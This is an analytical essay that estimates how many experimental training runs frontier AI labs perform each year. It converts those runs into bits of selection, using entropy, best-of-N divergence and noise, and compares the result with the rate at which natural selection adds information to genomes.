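
| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
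| Compute outside final runs | 6.2 | 8.4 | 11.5 |
| Synthetic data | −2.4 | −1.7 | −1.2 |
| Left after idle time of 30%, 20% or 10% | 2.7 | 5.4 | 9.3 |
| Left after evaluation of 20%, 15% or 10% | 2.1 | 4.6 | 8.3 |

About half of the compute outside final runs therefore went to test runs, failed runs and unreleased models. In the middle case, this is 850 million GPU-hours, 124 times as many as all the experiments for Olmo 3 used.

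### Spreading the compute over different sizes

No frontier company has published how it divides this compute between large and small runs. The next table uses three possible splits for the middle case. The equal split gives the same compute to each of six sizes. The split that favours large runs gives 40% to full-size runs, then 25%, 15%, 10%, 7% and 3% to progressively smaller sizes. The last column reverses those shares.

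| Size of run (GPT-4.5 = 1) | GPU-hours per run | Favouring large runs | Equal split | Favouring small runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 185 million | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 1/10 | 18.5 million | 12 | 8 | 3 |
| 1/100 | 1.85 million | 69 | 77 | 46 |
| 1/1,000 | 185,000 | 460 | 770 | 690 |
| 1/10,000 | 18,500 | 3,200 | 7,700 | 11,500 |
| 1/100,000 | 1,850 | 13,800 | 77,000 | 184,000 |
| All sizes | | 17,600 | 85,000 | 196,000 |

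The total varies elevenfold, almost entirely because of the smallest runs. Counting only runs at least a thousandth the size of GPT-4.5 gives totals of 540, 850 and 740. Including the low and high budgets widens the range to between about 250 and 1,500.

The total also depends on the smallest run size in the table, so a total number of runs means little without a stated minimum size. Even the smallest runs in the table are about twice the size of an average OLMo development run. Adding a seventh row for runs of 185 GPU-hours, and splitting the compute equally among all seven sizes, would raise the total from 85,000 runs to about 730,000.

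### Scaling the estimate to 2026

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified in May that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026 (Quartz, 2026). That figure may be too low, because OpenAI's spending accelerated sharply in the second half of the year, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026).

R&D's share of that spending is uncertain. It was about 74% in 2024, and Epoch AI thinks compute was split roughly evenly between R&D and serving customers in 2025. Audited accounts suggest more than half. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* reports that OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion in 2025, including $10.59 billion (62%) for R&D. That R&D payment alone exceeds the $9 billion that Epoch AI had projected for all of OpenAI's R&D compute that year. The Decoder reports a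 company forecast of $665 billion to train and run models through 2030, with nearly $440 billion (66%) going to training. A share of 60% is a reasonable middle value, with 50% and 74% as limits.

No one has published an estimate of the cost of a 2026 final run. GPT-6 Astra's training used more than 100,000 chips. Epoch AI rates each of Nvidia's GB200 chips at about 2.5 H100s. If the training used exactly 100,000 GB200s and took 122 days, the middle estimate for GPT-4.5, it would have used 740 million H100-hours, four times as many as GPT-4.5.

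The other steps follow the 2024 calculation. Final runs take 13% of R&D compute, between the 10% from dollars and the 16% from chip-hours, and 55% of the rest goes to test runs, failed runs and unreleased models:

R&D compute = $50 billion × 0.60 = $30 billion

outside final runs = $30 billion × 0.87 ≈ $26 billion

in H100-hours = $26 billion ÷ $2.12 ≈ 12.3 billion

for runs of all sizes = 12.3 billion × 0.55 ≈ 6.8 billion

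in full-size runs = 6.8 billion ÷ 740 million ≈ 9

The low and high assumptions for R&D's share, final runs and the deductions give an answer between 5 and 15. The ranges below combine those limits with all three ways of splitting the compute.

| Size of run (GPT-6 Astra = 1) | H100-hours per run | Runs in 2026, equal split | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 740 million | 1.5 | 0 to 6 |
| 1/10 | 74 million | 15 | 3 to 40 |
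| 1/100 | 7.4 million | 150 | 50 to 250 |
| 1/1,000 | 740,000 | 1,500 | 500 to 2,500 |
| 1/10,000 | 74,000 | 15,000 | 3,000 to 40,000 |
| 1/100,000 | 7,400 | 150,000 | 14,000 to 600,000 |

The compute for test runs is eight times the 2024 amount, but the final run has grown fourfold, so the number of test runs at any given fraction of the final run's size only doubles. If OpenAI had kept its test runs at their 2024 sizes, it could have done eight times as many.

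Anthropic's budget would pay for somewhat fewer runs of these sizes. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts its third-quarter spending at nearly $10 billion. If the fourth quarter matches that and R&D takes about 70% of the year's total, Anthropic would spend $20 billion on R&D compute in 2026, two-thirds of the OpenAI figure.

### Checks on the estimate

The AI 2027 forecast divides compute very differently. For 2024, Dean assigned 40% of OpenAI's total compute to training runs, 20% to synthetic data and only 4% to research experiments. That 4% is an average of 10,000 H100s, or 88 million GPU-hours over the year, about a tenth of the middle estimate above. Dean called this part of the forecast a best guess.

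Later evidence contradicts Dean's split if "training runs" means final runs. His split would give final runs 62% of R&D compute, compared with 10% to 16% at OpenAI and no more than 23% in the central estimates for MiniMax and Z.ai. But the two large efforts that Dean describes, four months of pretraining and two and a half months of reinforcement learning on 100,000 chips, would use only about 22% of OpenAI's compute, not the 40% in his split. If failed, unreleased and trial runs used the other 18%, adding them to the research experiments gives about 490 million GPU-hours. That is 2.6 times GPT-4.5's compute, near the low end of the range for 2024. Dean's total for 2025 is closer to later evidence. It averages 1 million H100s, compared with the 900,000 implied by OpenAI's power use.

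Data centres are now large enough for the bigger test runs in the table. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do 23 training runs the size of GPT-4 every month, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). GPT-4.5 used about seven times as much compute as GPT-4, so the site could do about three runs of that size a month. Under the assumptions above, GPT-4's training run would be about 1/30 the size of GPT-6 Astra's. OpenAI can therefore run dozens of GPT-4-sized experiments a year, each of which would have been a frontier training run in 2023.

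The number of researchers limits how many small runs a lab can do. Dean assumed that OpenAI had 1,000 employees in 2024. Under the equal split, each would have had to start 85 runs a year, or between one and two a week. Under the split favouring small runs, each would have had to start nearly four a week. Both rates are plausible even if only some employees ran experiments, because a single command can launch a whole sweep. If the average run had been as small as the Allen Institute's 840 GPU-hours, the middle budget would have covered a million runs, or about four per employee every working day. People would have struggled to interpret that many results one by one, though software could have analysed large sweeps.

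Public research gives little reason to rule out very high totals. The Step Law's 3,700 runs would have used about 0.1% of the compute in OpenAI's middle estimate for 2024. OpenAI has published a trend but no count.

### Which assumptions matter most

The estimated number of runs depends far more on the average size of a test run than on anything else. If OpenAI's test runs in 2024 had averaged 1/300 of a final run, as the Allen Institute's 7-billion-parameter experiments did when measured by energy, the middle budget would have covered about 1,400 of them. If they had averaged 840 GPU-hours, as the Allen Institute's did, it would have covered a million. The equal split, with an average of 10,000 GPU-hours per run, falls between the two.

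The estimate of full-size runs depends most on how compute is divided between run sizes. Changing that division moves the 2024 estimate from 0.1 to 1.8. The history of the GPT series supports a low figure, though outsiders might not have heard about abandoned runs.

Uncertainty about money has a smaller effect. Depending on the deductions and on whether the calculation uses dollars or chip-hours, the highest 2024 estimate is four times the lowest. A different accounting period for OpenAI's research spending could lower the amount it spent outside final runs by about a fifth or raise it by up to two-thirds. R&D's share of the 2026 budget changes the result by half at most. GPT-6 Astra's training time could matter more, since a run twice as long would halve the number of tests at each fraction of its size, though it would not change how many 10,000-hour experiments OpenAI could afford.

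### Which experiments belong to a model

All these estimates cover a company's whole year, not a single model. OpenAI made seven releases in 2026, with one established and one probable new pretraining run. The equal split gives about 167,000 runs for the year, or 24,000 per release and 83,000 per new base model. Dividing the runs this way is artificial, because a test of an optimizer can help every later model.

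Denain and Wu count shared pretraining only once. The same rule works for experiments when the total covers a line of models. For a single release, however, it makes sense to include every experiment whose result shaped the recipe, even if other releases also used that result. The totals for separate releases will then overlap, so adding them together would count some experiments more than once.

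Including experiments from earlier years increases the number of runs much more than it increases compute. If R&D spending triples each year, all earlier years together add 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 and so on, or half of the latest year's spending. But if test runs get larger at the same rate as final runs, each earlier year adds a similar number of runs. The equal split gives 85,000 runs for 2024 and 167,000 for 2026. Adding about 120,000 for 2025 makes the three-year total more than twice the 2026 figure. According to Quartz, Brockman put OpenAI's 2017 computing bill at about $30 million. That is less than a thousandth of the 2026 bill, but some choices from that time could still be part of the recipe.

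Whether to include these inherited experiments depends on the purpose of the count. An estimate of the next model's cost should leave them out, because OpenAI has already paid for them. An estimate of how much of a model's design came from trial and error should include them, along with useful experiments at other companies and universities. But adding up the runs would overstate the amount of trial and error, because developers often repeat old tests on new models, as Hugging Face did with its mix of web pages.

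Synthetic data makes it harder to decide which training runs count toward a model. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's training compute should include the compute used to train a larger model that generated its data. Dean guessed that OpenAI used GPT-4.5, then known as Orion, to generate 5 trillion tokens for training its reasoning models. If that is right, the largest training run behind o3 may have been GPT-4.5's final run.

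## How many bits of selection the choices could supply

The equal split of OpenAI's compute gives about 167,000 training runs for 2026. The share of a finished recipe that those runs could account for depends on how far each one narrowed the candidates. Picking one of N candidates supplies at most log₂ N bits, so the limit is 4.8 bits for the 27 private models that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. If the 3,700 models behind the Step Law had been rivals for release, the limit would have been 11.9 bits, which is only 2.5 times as high for 137 times as many candidates.

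### Successive choices

Developers usually make a series of choices rather than one choice from a large field, and the bits add up because the numbers of options multiply. For SmolLM3, Hugging Face compared six versions of attention and five mixes of web pages. Those 11 runs let it choose among 6 × 5 = 30 combinations, which supplied up to log₂ 30, or 4.9 bits. Choosing one of 11 finished models would have supplied at most log₂ 11, or 3.5 bits.

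A series of keep-or-discard tests gets still more from each run, because the current recipe always serves as one of the two candidates. Each new run can then supply a whole bit, but only if keeping and discarding were equally likely beforehand. If developers keep a share p of the changes they test, the average test supplies at most the entropy of its outcome:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

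Karpathy's agent kept 20 of about 700 changes. Keeping a change was rare, so each kept change counts for log₂ (700 ÷ 20), or 5.1 bits. Each discarded one counts for only 0.04 bits, because discarding was what anyone would have expected. The 20 kept changes supply 103 bits and the 680 discarded ones 28, which makes 131 in all. The same calculation works for the two other autoresearch counts that Garry's List gives:

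| Tests | Kept | Bits per test, at most | Total bits, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 20 | 0.19 | 131 |
| 276 | 29 | 0.48 | 134 |
| 83 | 15 | 0.68 | 57 |

The search with 276 tests could supply slightly more bits of selection than the one with 700, because its outcomes were harder to predict. But a lax test also raises the share of changes kept by letting useless ones through, so the entropy of the outcomes is only an upper limit on the bits supplied.

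### The best of N

People who study the answers of language models often measure selection in another way. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers to a question and a program returns the one with the highest score. The Kullback-Leibler divergence then measures how far the distribution of returned answers has moved from the distribution of ordinary ones. Its usual formula is

divergence = ln N − (N − 1)/N nats

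where a nat is 1.44 bits. For 27 candidates this gives 2.33 nats, or 3.4 bits, compared with the 4.8 bits of log₂ 27.

To derive the formula, we give every possible candidate a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of candidates that are worse. A randomly drawn candidate is equally likely to have any rank. The chance that all N candidates rank below u is u^N, so the winner's rank has the density N × u^(N−1). The divergence is the average logarithm of that density for the winner, which is ln N + (N − 1) × (average of ln u). For the best of N, the average of ln u is −1/N, so the divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N.

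The divergence measures how unusual the winner's quality is, while log₂ N counts the bits needed to identify the winner among the candidates present. The two would be equal if the best of 27 always came from the top 1/27 of all possible candidates. But in 36% of cases none of the 27 is in that group and the winner comes from lower down, so the divergence is smaller than log₂ N.

| Candidates | log₂ N | Divergence in bits | Winner's average quality, in standard deviations above the mean |
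|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 27 | 4.8 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 5.2 | 2.5 |
| 3,700 | 11.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 |

The last column assumes normally distributed quality and perfect scores.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is only an upper bound, though many papers had treated it as exact. In the paper's counterexample, a model gives one of two answers with equal probability, and one is better. However many times the model tries, selection can at most make the better answer certain, which supplies one bit, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is close to the true value only when the N answers are unlikely to include duplicates. Similarly, if 100 proposed changes to a recipe are two ideas in different wording, choosing among them supplies about one bit.

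Beirami and colleagues' bound assumed a finite number of possible answers. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extended the bound to continuous outcomes, so the bound also covers settings such as the learning rate.

### What noise takes away

These limits assume that the candidate with the best score really is the best. A small model's score is only a rough guide to what a change would do in a frontier model. Fruit of Preterition's *Selection As Noisy Channel*, a blog post on the mathematics of natural selection, describes a similar problem in biology: selection acts on an animal's body, which is an imperfect guide to its genes. The post borrows a formula from communications engineering for how much can get through such noise. If the signal and the noise are both normally distributed, the limit for each reading is

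½ × log₂ (1 + variance of the signal ÷ variance of the noise)

If test scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, true quality contributes a third as much variance to the scores as noise does, and each score provides 0.21 bits of information about the candidate's quality.

For normally distributed candidates, the average gain from picking the top score is the gain with perfect scores multiplied by the correlation. The best of 100 is then worth much less:

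| Correlation of scores with true quality | Average gain from the best of 100, in standard deviations | Perfectly measured candidates needed for the same gain | Divergence in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.51 | 100 | 5.2 |
| 0.8 | 2.01 | 27 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 6 | 1.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | Fewer than 2 | 0.2 |

With a correlation of 0.5, 94 of the 100 runs are in effect wasted. A developer would then often do better to test fewer candidates more carefully.

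A comparison of two equally likely options supplies 1 − H(e) bits if it gives the wrong answer with probability e. Comparisons of small models in *DataDecide* identified the better of two data recipes about 80% of the time, which supplies 0.28 bits per comparison. The very low learning rates that Wang and colleagues recommend raised the share of correct rankings from roughly 78% to 88%, which nearly doubles the information per comparison, from 0.24 to 0.47 bits.

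Errors also build up over several changes of scale. Suppose that a small model's results correctly predict a medium model's 80% of the time, the medium model's results predict a frontier model's equally well, and the errors are independent. The small model's results then correctly predict the frontier model's 68% of the time, including the cases where two errors cancel, and each result supplies only 0.10 bits. Repeating the small run with new random seeds can't fix this, since the difference between small and large models remains. But many wrong results concern options that are almost equally good, so the lost bits may have little effect on the finished model.

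Noise has a similar effect on a long series of tests. Suppose that 20 of Karpathy's 700 changes helped, and that the test caught 80% of those and wrongly passed 1% of the rest. The agent would have kept about 23 changes, seven of them useless. Its decisions would contain about 76 bits of information on which changes help, instead of the 131 bits from a test that made no errors.

Reusing one benchmark causes another problem, because developers gradually fit their recipe to its particular questions. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021) explains why it matters whether researchers design their models before seeing any results. If they design t models in advance and test them all on n questions, the largest gap between measured and true error grows only as √(ln t ÷ n). If each new model draws on earlier results, the gap can grow as √(t ÷ n). For 1,000 models and 10,000 questions, ignoring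 constant factors, the first formula gives 2.6 percentage points and the second gives 32.

The second figure is a worst case. Arora and Zhang cite a study that used fresh questions to retest entries from about 100 contests on Kaggle, a data-science site, and found little sign of such overfitting. Still, some of the bits that a benchmark supplies are specific to that benchmark.

### Fitted curves

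The runs behind the Step Law went into fitted curves, and the value of a curve depends on how precisely it fixes a setting:

bits = log₂ (range of plausible values before ÷ range afterwards)

For a model of SmolLM3's size and training length, the four published formulas give learning rates that differ by up to a factor of 16. If the Step Law narrowed that range to a factor of 1.5, the range would shrink to about a seventh of its width on a logarithmic scale, which would supply 2.8 bits. The Step Law study's grid of batch sizes covered a factor of 127, and narrowing that to a factor of 2 would supply another 2.8 bits. The whole study would then supply about 5.6 bits for that one model, or 0.0015 bits per run.

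The two formulas contain five constants. If the runs fixed each one to a hundredth of its plausible range, the study supplied 33 bits, which every later model can use. More runs would add little, because random errors in a fitted constant typically shrink with the square root of the number of runs. Each further bit per constant therefore takes four times as many runs.

Data mixtures have more numbers to fix. A mixture of 64 sources has 63 free proportions, since all 64 must add up to 100%. A swarm that halved the plausible range of every free proportion would supply 63 bits. With 288 sources, the number used in one test of LinMix, it would supply 287. These are probably curve fitting's largest contributions to a recipe, although many of the proportions hardly affect the model.

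### Totals for a frontier model

OpenAI's estimated runs for 2026 can now be converted to bits. No laboratory has published how many of its tests led to a change, so the three estimates use different assumptions:

- The low estimate uses the fewest runs at each size and 0.10 bits per test, as for a result that has to carry over two changes of scale.
- The middle estimate uses the equal split and 0.28 bits per test, as for a comparison that is right 80% of the time.
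- The high estimate uses the most runs at each size and a whole bit for every run.

The low and middle estimates also assume that settling a question takes ten runs when the runs are a thousandth of full size or smaller. Developers do most of their sweeps and repeats at that scale. Each larger run counts as one test. The first row of the table covers the choice of a post-trained version for each of OpenAI's seven releases in 2026. It uses 2, 27 or 1,000 candidates, with no deduction for noise.

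| Level of search | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-trained versions | 7 | 33 | 70 |
| Full-size runs | 0 | 0.4 | 6 |
| Runs at 1/10 of full size | 0.3 | 4 | 40 |
| Runs at 1/100 | 5 | 42 | 250 |
| Runs at 1/1,000 | 5 | 42 | 2,500 |
| Runs at 1/10,000 | 30 | 420 | 40,000 |
| Runs at 1/100,000 | 140 | 4,200 | 600,000 |
| Total bits | 190 | 4,700 | 640,000 |

No developer could reach the high total, because that would require half of all proposed changes to succeed, every verdict to be correct, and no run to repeat or refine another. The smallest runs supply almost 90% of the middle total. If they mostly belonged to large curve-fitting studies, and supplied 0.0015 bits each as in the Step Law example, that total would fall to about 770 bits.

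All the figures cover one year. Adding the runs from 2024 and 2025 would slightly more than double the middle total, to about 10,000 bits, if none of the older results had become obsolete.

The length of a recipe provides a separate check. Arora and Zhang imagined an expert who knew everything about the field up to the day a test set was created, but nothing later, and asked how many bits of instructions the expert would need to reproduce a new model. Anything the expert already knew can't have come from results on that test, so the length of the instructions limits how much those results could have shaped the recipe.

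For the image classifiers ResNet-152 and DenseNet-264, the message took between about 360 and 1,030 bits. A frontier language model has many more stages and data sources, so its recipe could plausibly be several times as long, which is consistent with the middle total of 4,700 bits. At one bit per character, Arora and Zhang's estimate for compressed technical English, 4,700 bits is about two pages of text, and the high total would fill a book of more than 100,000 words.

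### What a count of bits misses

The number of bits depends on what the researchers proposed. A team that tests eight designs and picks one gets up to three bits from the tests, while an experienced engineer who goes straight to the same design gets none from tests, although the resulting model is identical. Prior knowledge also shortens the description of a model. At one bit per character of English, describing ResNet-152 takes 729 bits for an expert who has never seen AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the deep-learning boom, and 426 for one who has. Better proposals probably also explain much of Claude Opus 5.5's lead over o1 in *TasteVal*, but a count of tests leaves them out.

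A few bits can also have a very large effect. Choosing between the transformer and an older kind of network takes one bit. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a version of OLMo 2 from early in mid-training in 16 separate runs of reinforcement learning with random rewards, all using the same stored answers. The model initially solved 13.5% of a set of synthetic arithmetic problems. The runs ended at 18% on average, but the best one reached 80%. Picking that run supplies at most four bits and gains 62 percentage points over an average run.

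The researchers did the same with a slightly earlier version of the model, from the end of pretraining. The average run ended at about 3% and the best at 9.5%, so the same four bits gained only about 6 points. The random rewards contained no information about which answers were correct, so Mao and colleagues attribute the improvement to abilities the model already had but did not reliably use. A bit of selection gains more when the candidates differ more, and training had made the later version's candidates differ far more.

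The totals count only the decision to keep or reject a change, but a run also produces a loss curve and often dozens of benchmark scores. Researchers who learn a model's loss to within a thousandth of its plausible range gain about ten bits about that number, even if they reject the change. They can use it to predict other results or to stop proposing a whole class of changes. Because a run can improve later proposals in this way, it can contribute more than one bit to a recipe, and the high total is an upper limit only on what selection contributes.

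### How fast natural selection accumulates information

Biologists have also tried to measure in bits how much information natural selection adds to a genome. Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, defined genetic information by how unlikely a genome would be to arise by chance. He argued that selection can add this information at a rate proportional to the genetic load, the reproduction a population loses because some members still carry an inferior variant of a gene.

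An earlier result by the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane helps explain the connection. Fruit of Preterition shows that when a better variant spreads from a starting frequency p₀ to the whole population, the total load over all generations is −ln p₀, however strong the selection is. Stronger selection imposes a larger load in each generation but takes fewer generations. For a variant that starts at one copy per million, the total is 13.8. At the load Kimura used, 0.199 per generation, the spread would take 69 generations. Making this variant universal supplies log₂ 1,000,000, or 19.9 bits, which is 0.29 bits per generation. Kimura estimated that, at about that rate, animals have accumulated some 10⁸ bits in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period.

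R. P. Worden's *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (1995), which accounted for sexual reproduction, reached a similar limit, typically a small fraction of a bit per generation. The physicist David MacKay disagreed. In his model, an asexual population gains up to about one bit per generation, but a sexual one can gain on the order of √G bits, where G is the size of the genome. Worden replied that MacKay had assumed the effects of genes on fitness simply add up, which Worden considered unrealistic for any living thing.

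In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky (2007) tried to use the speed limit to bound the size of a useful genome. If two parents have 16 children and two survive, selection has eliminated seven-eighths of them, which is three bits. He assumed about one bit per generation for mammals. Copying errors damage about one DNA base in 10⁸ per generation, and he assumed that removing each harmful mutation requires one death. Selection could then maintain at most about 10⁸ meaningful bases, or 25 megabytes.

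His own simulation did not confirm this, and he added a warning to the post. According to a later summary on the forum LessWrong, the likely mistake was overlooking that one death can remove several harmful mutations at once. If the members of a population carry 10,000 harmful mutations on average, the worse half carries roughly 100 more than the better half, because such a number varies randomly by about its square root. Removing the worse half lowers the average by dozens of mutations. Under those assumptions, the information that selection can maintain grows with the inverse square of the mutation rate, so it can be far more than 25 megabytes. Yudkowsky withdrew the calculation but still thought that about one bit per generation matched the observed pace of evolution.

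Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, explain why the early limits were so strict. They measure information as the divergence between what evolves with selection and what would evolve without it, and they prove that

information gained per generation ≤ k × N × C

Here N is the size of the population, C measures in bits how much fitness varies within it, and k is 1 for asexual and 2 for sexual reproduction. Kimura and Worden had in effect left out the N. Their limits hold when selection is very strong. In the extreme case, only carriers of a new variant reproduce, so the variant takes over in one generation and the population gains one bit for each bit of C. When selection is weak and spread over many genes, a population can gain up to N times as much. With 10,000 individuals and C at 0.03, the limit is 600 bits per generation. The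 researchers doubt that evolution has kept up such a rate for long, because some selection is strong and some later reverses.

The table compares these rates with the middle total for OpenAI's 2026 runs.

| Assumptions | Bits per generation | Generations to accumulate 4,700 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Strong selection, load of 0.199 | 0.29 | 16,000 |
| Mammals, half of the offspring eliminated | 1 | 4,700 |
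| Weak selection on many genes, 10,000 individuals | Up to 600 | At least 8 |
| Sexual reproduction, additive effects, 10⁸ relevant sites | About 10,000 | Less than 1 |

A year of experiments at a frontier laboratory therefore supplies as much selection as 1 to 16,000 generations of animals. The range is wide partly because biologists disagree about how much selection one generation supplies, a question first studied in 1961.

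Comparing individual trials is more informative. Hledík and colleagues note that in genetic algorithms, which imitate evolution on a computer, the maximum gain is proportional to the number of candidates evaluated. If half of an asexual population fails to reproduce, C is one bit, so the limit is one bit per individual. That is also the most a keep-or-discard test can supply per run. In their example with 10,000 animals, selection gains at most 0.06 bits per animal. The middle estimate for OpenAI is 0.03 bits per run. Selection by researchers and natural selection may therefore be about equally weak per trial, but there have been vastly more trials in nature.

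Natural selection also uses most of its capacity to remove new mutations, which only preserves earlier gains. A recipe stored on a computer doesn't decay this way, although a result can go out of date as models grow.

A commenter on the 2007 post, whom Yudkowsky addresses as Aaronson, objected to equating the bits that selection supplies with the bits that do something useful. He imagined a program that grows partly at random and partly based on its earlier code, while someone corrects K bits along the way. Only K bits were chosen, but nearly every bit of the finished program might have a function. The objection applies even more strongly to AI, because researchers choose a short recipe and training then sets billions of parameters.

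The information for those parameters comes mostly from the data. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At about four characters per token and one bit per character, that is 6 × 10¹³ bits, which is 13 billion times the middle total for OpenAI's choices and 90 million times the high one. The model can't retain all of it, since its 671 billion parameters hold at most about 10¹³ bits at 16 bits each. Even if gradient descent filled only 1% of that capacity, it would have put more than 100,000 times as much information into the model as the high total for selection.
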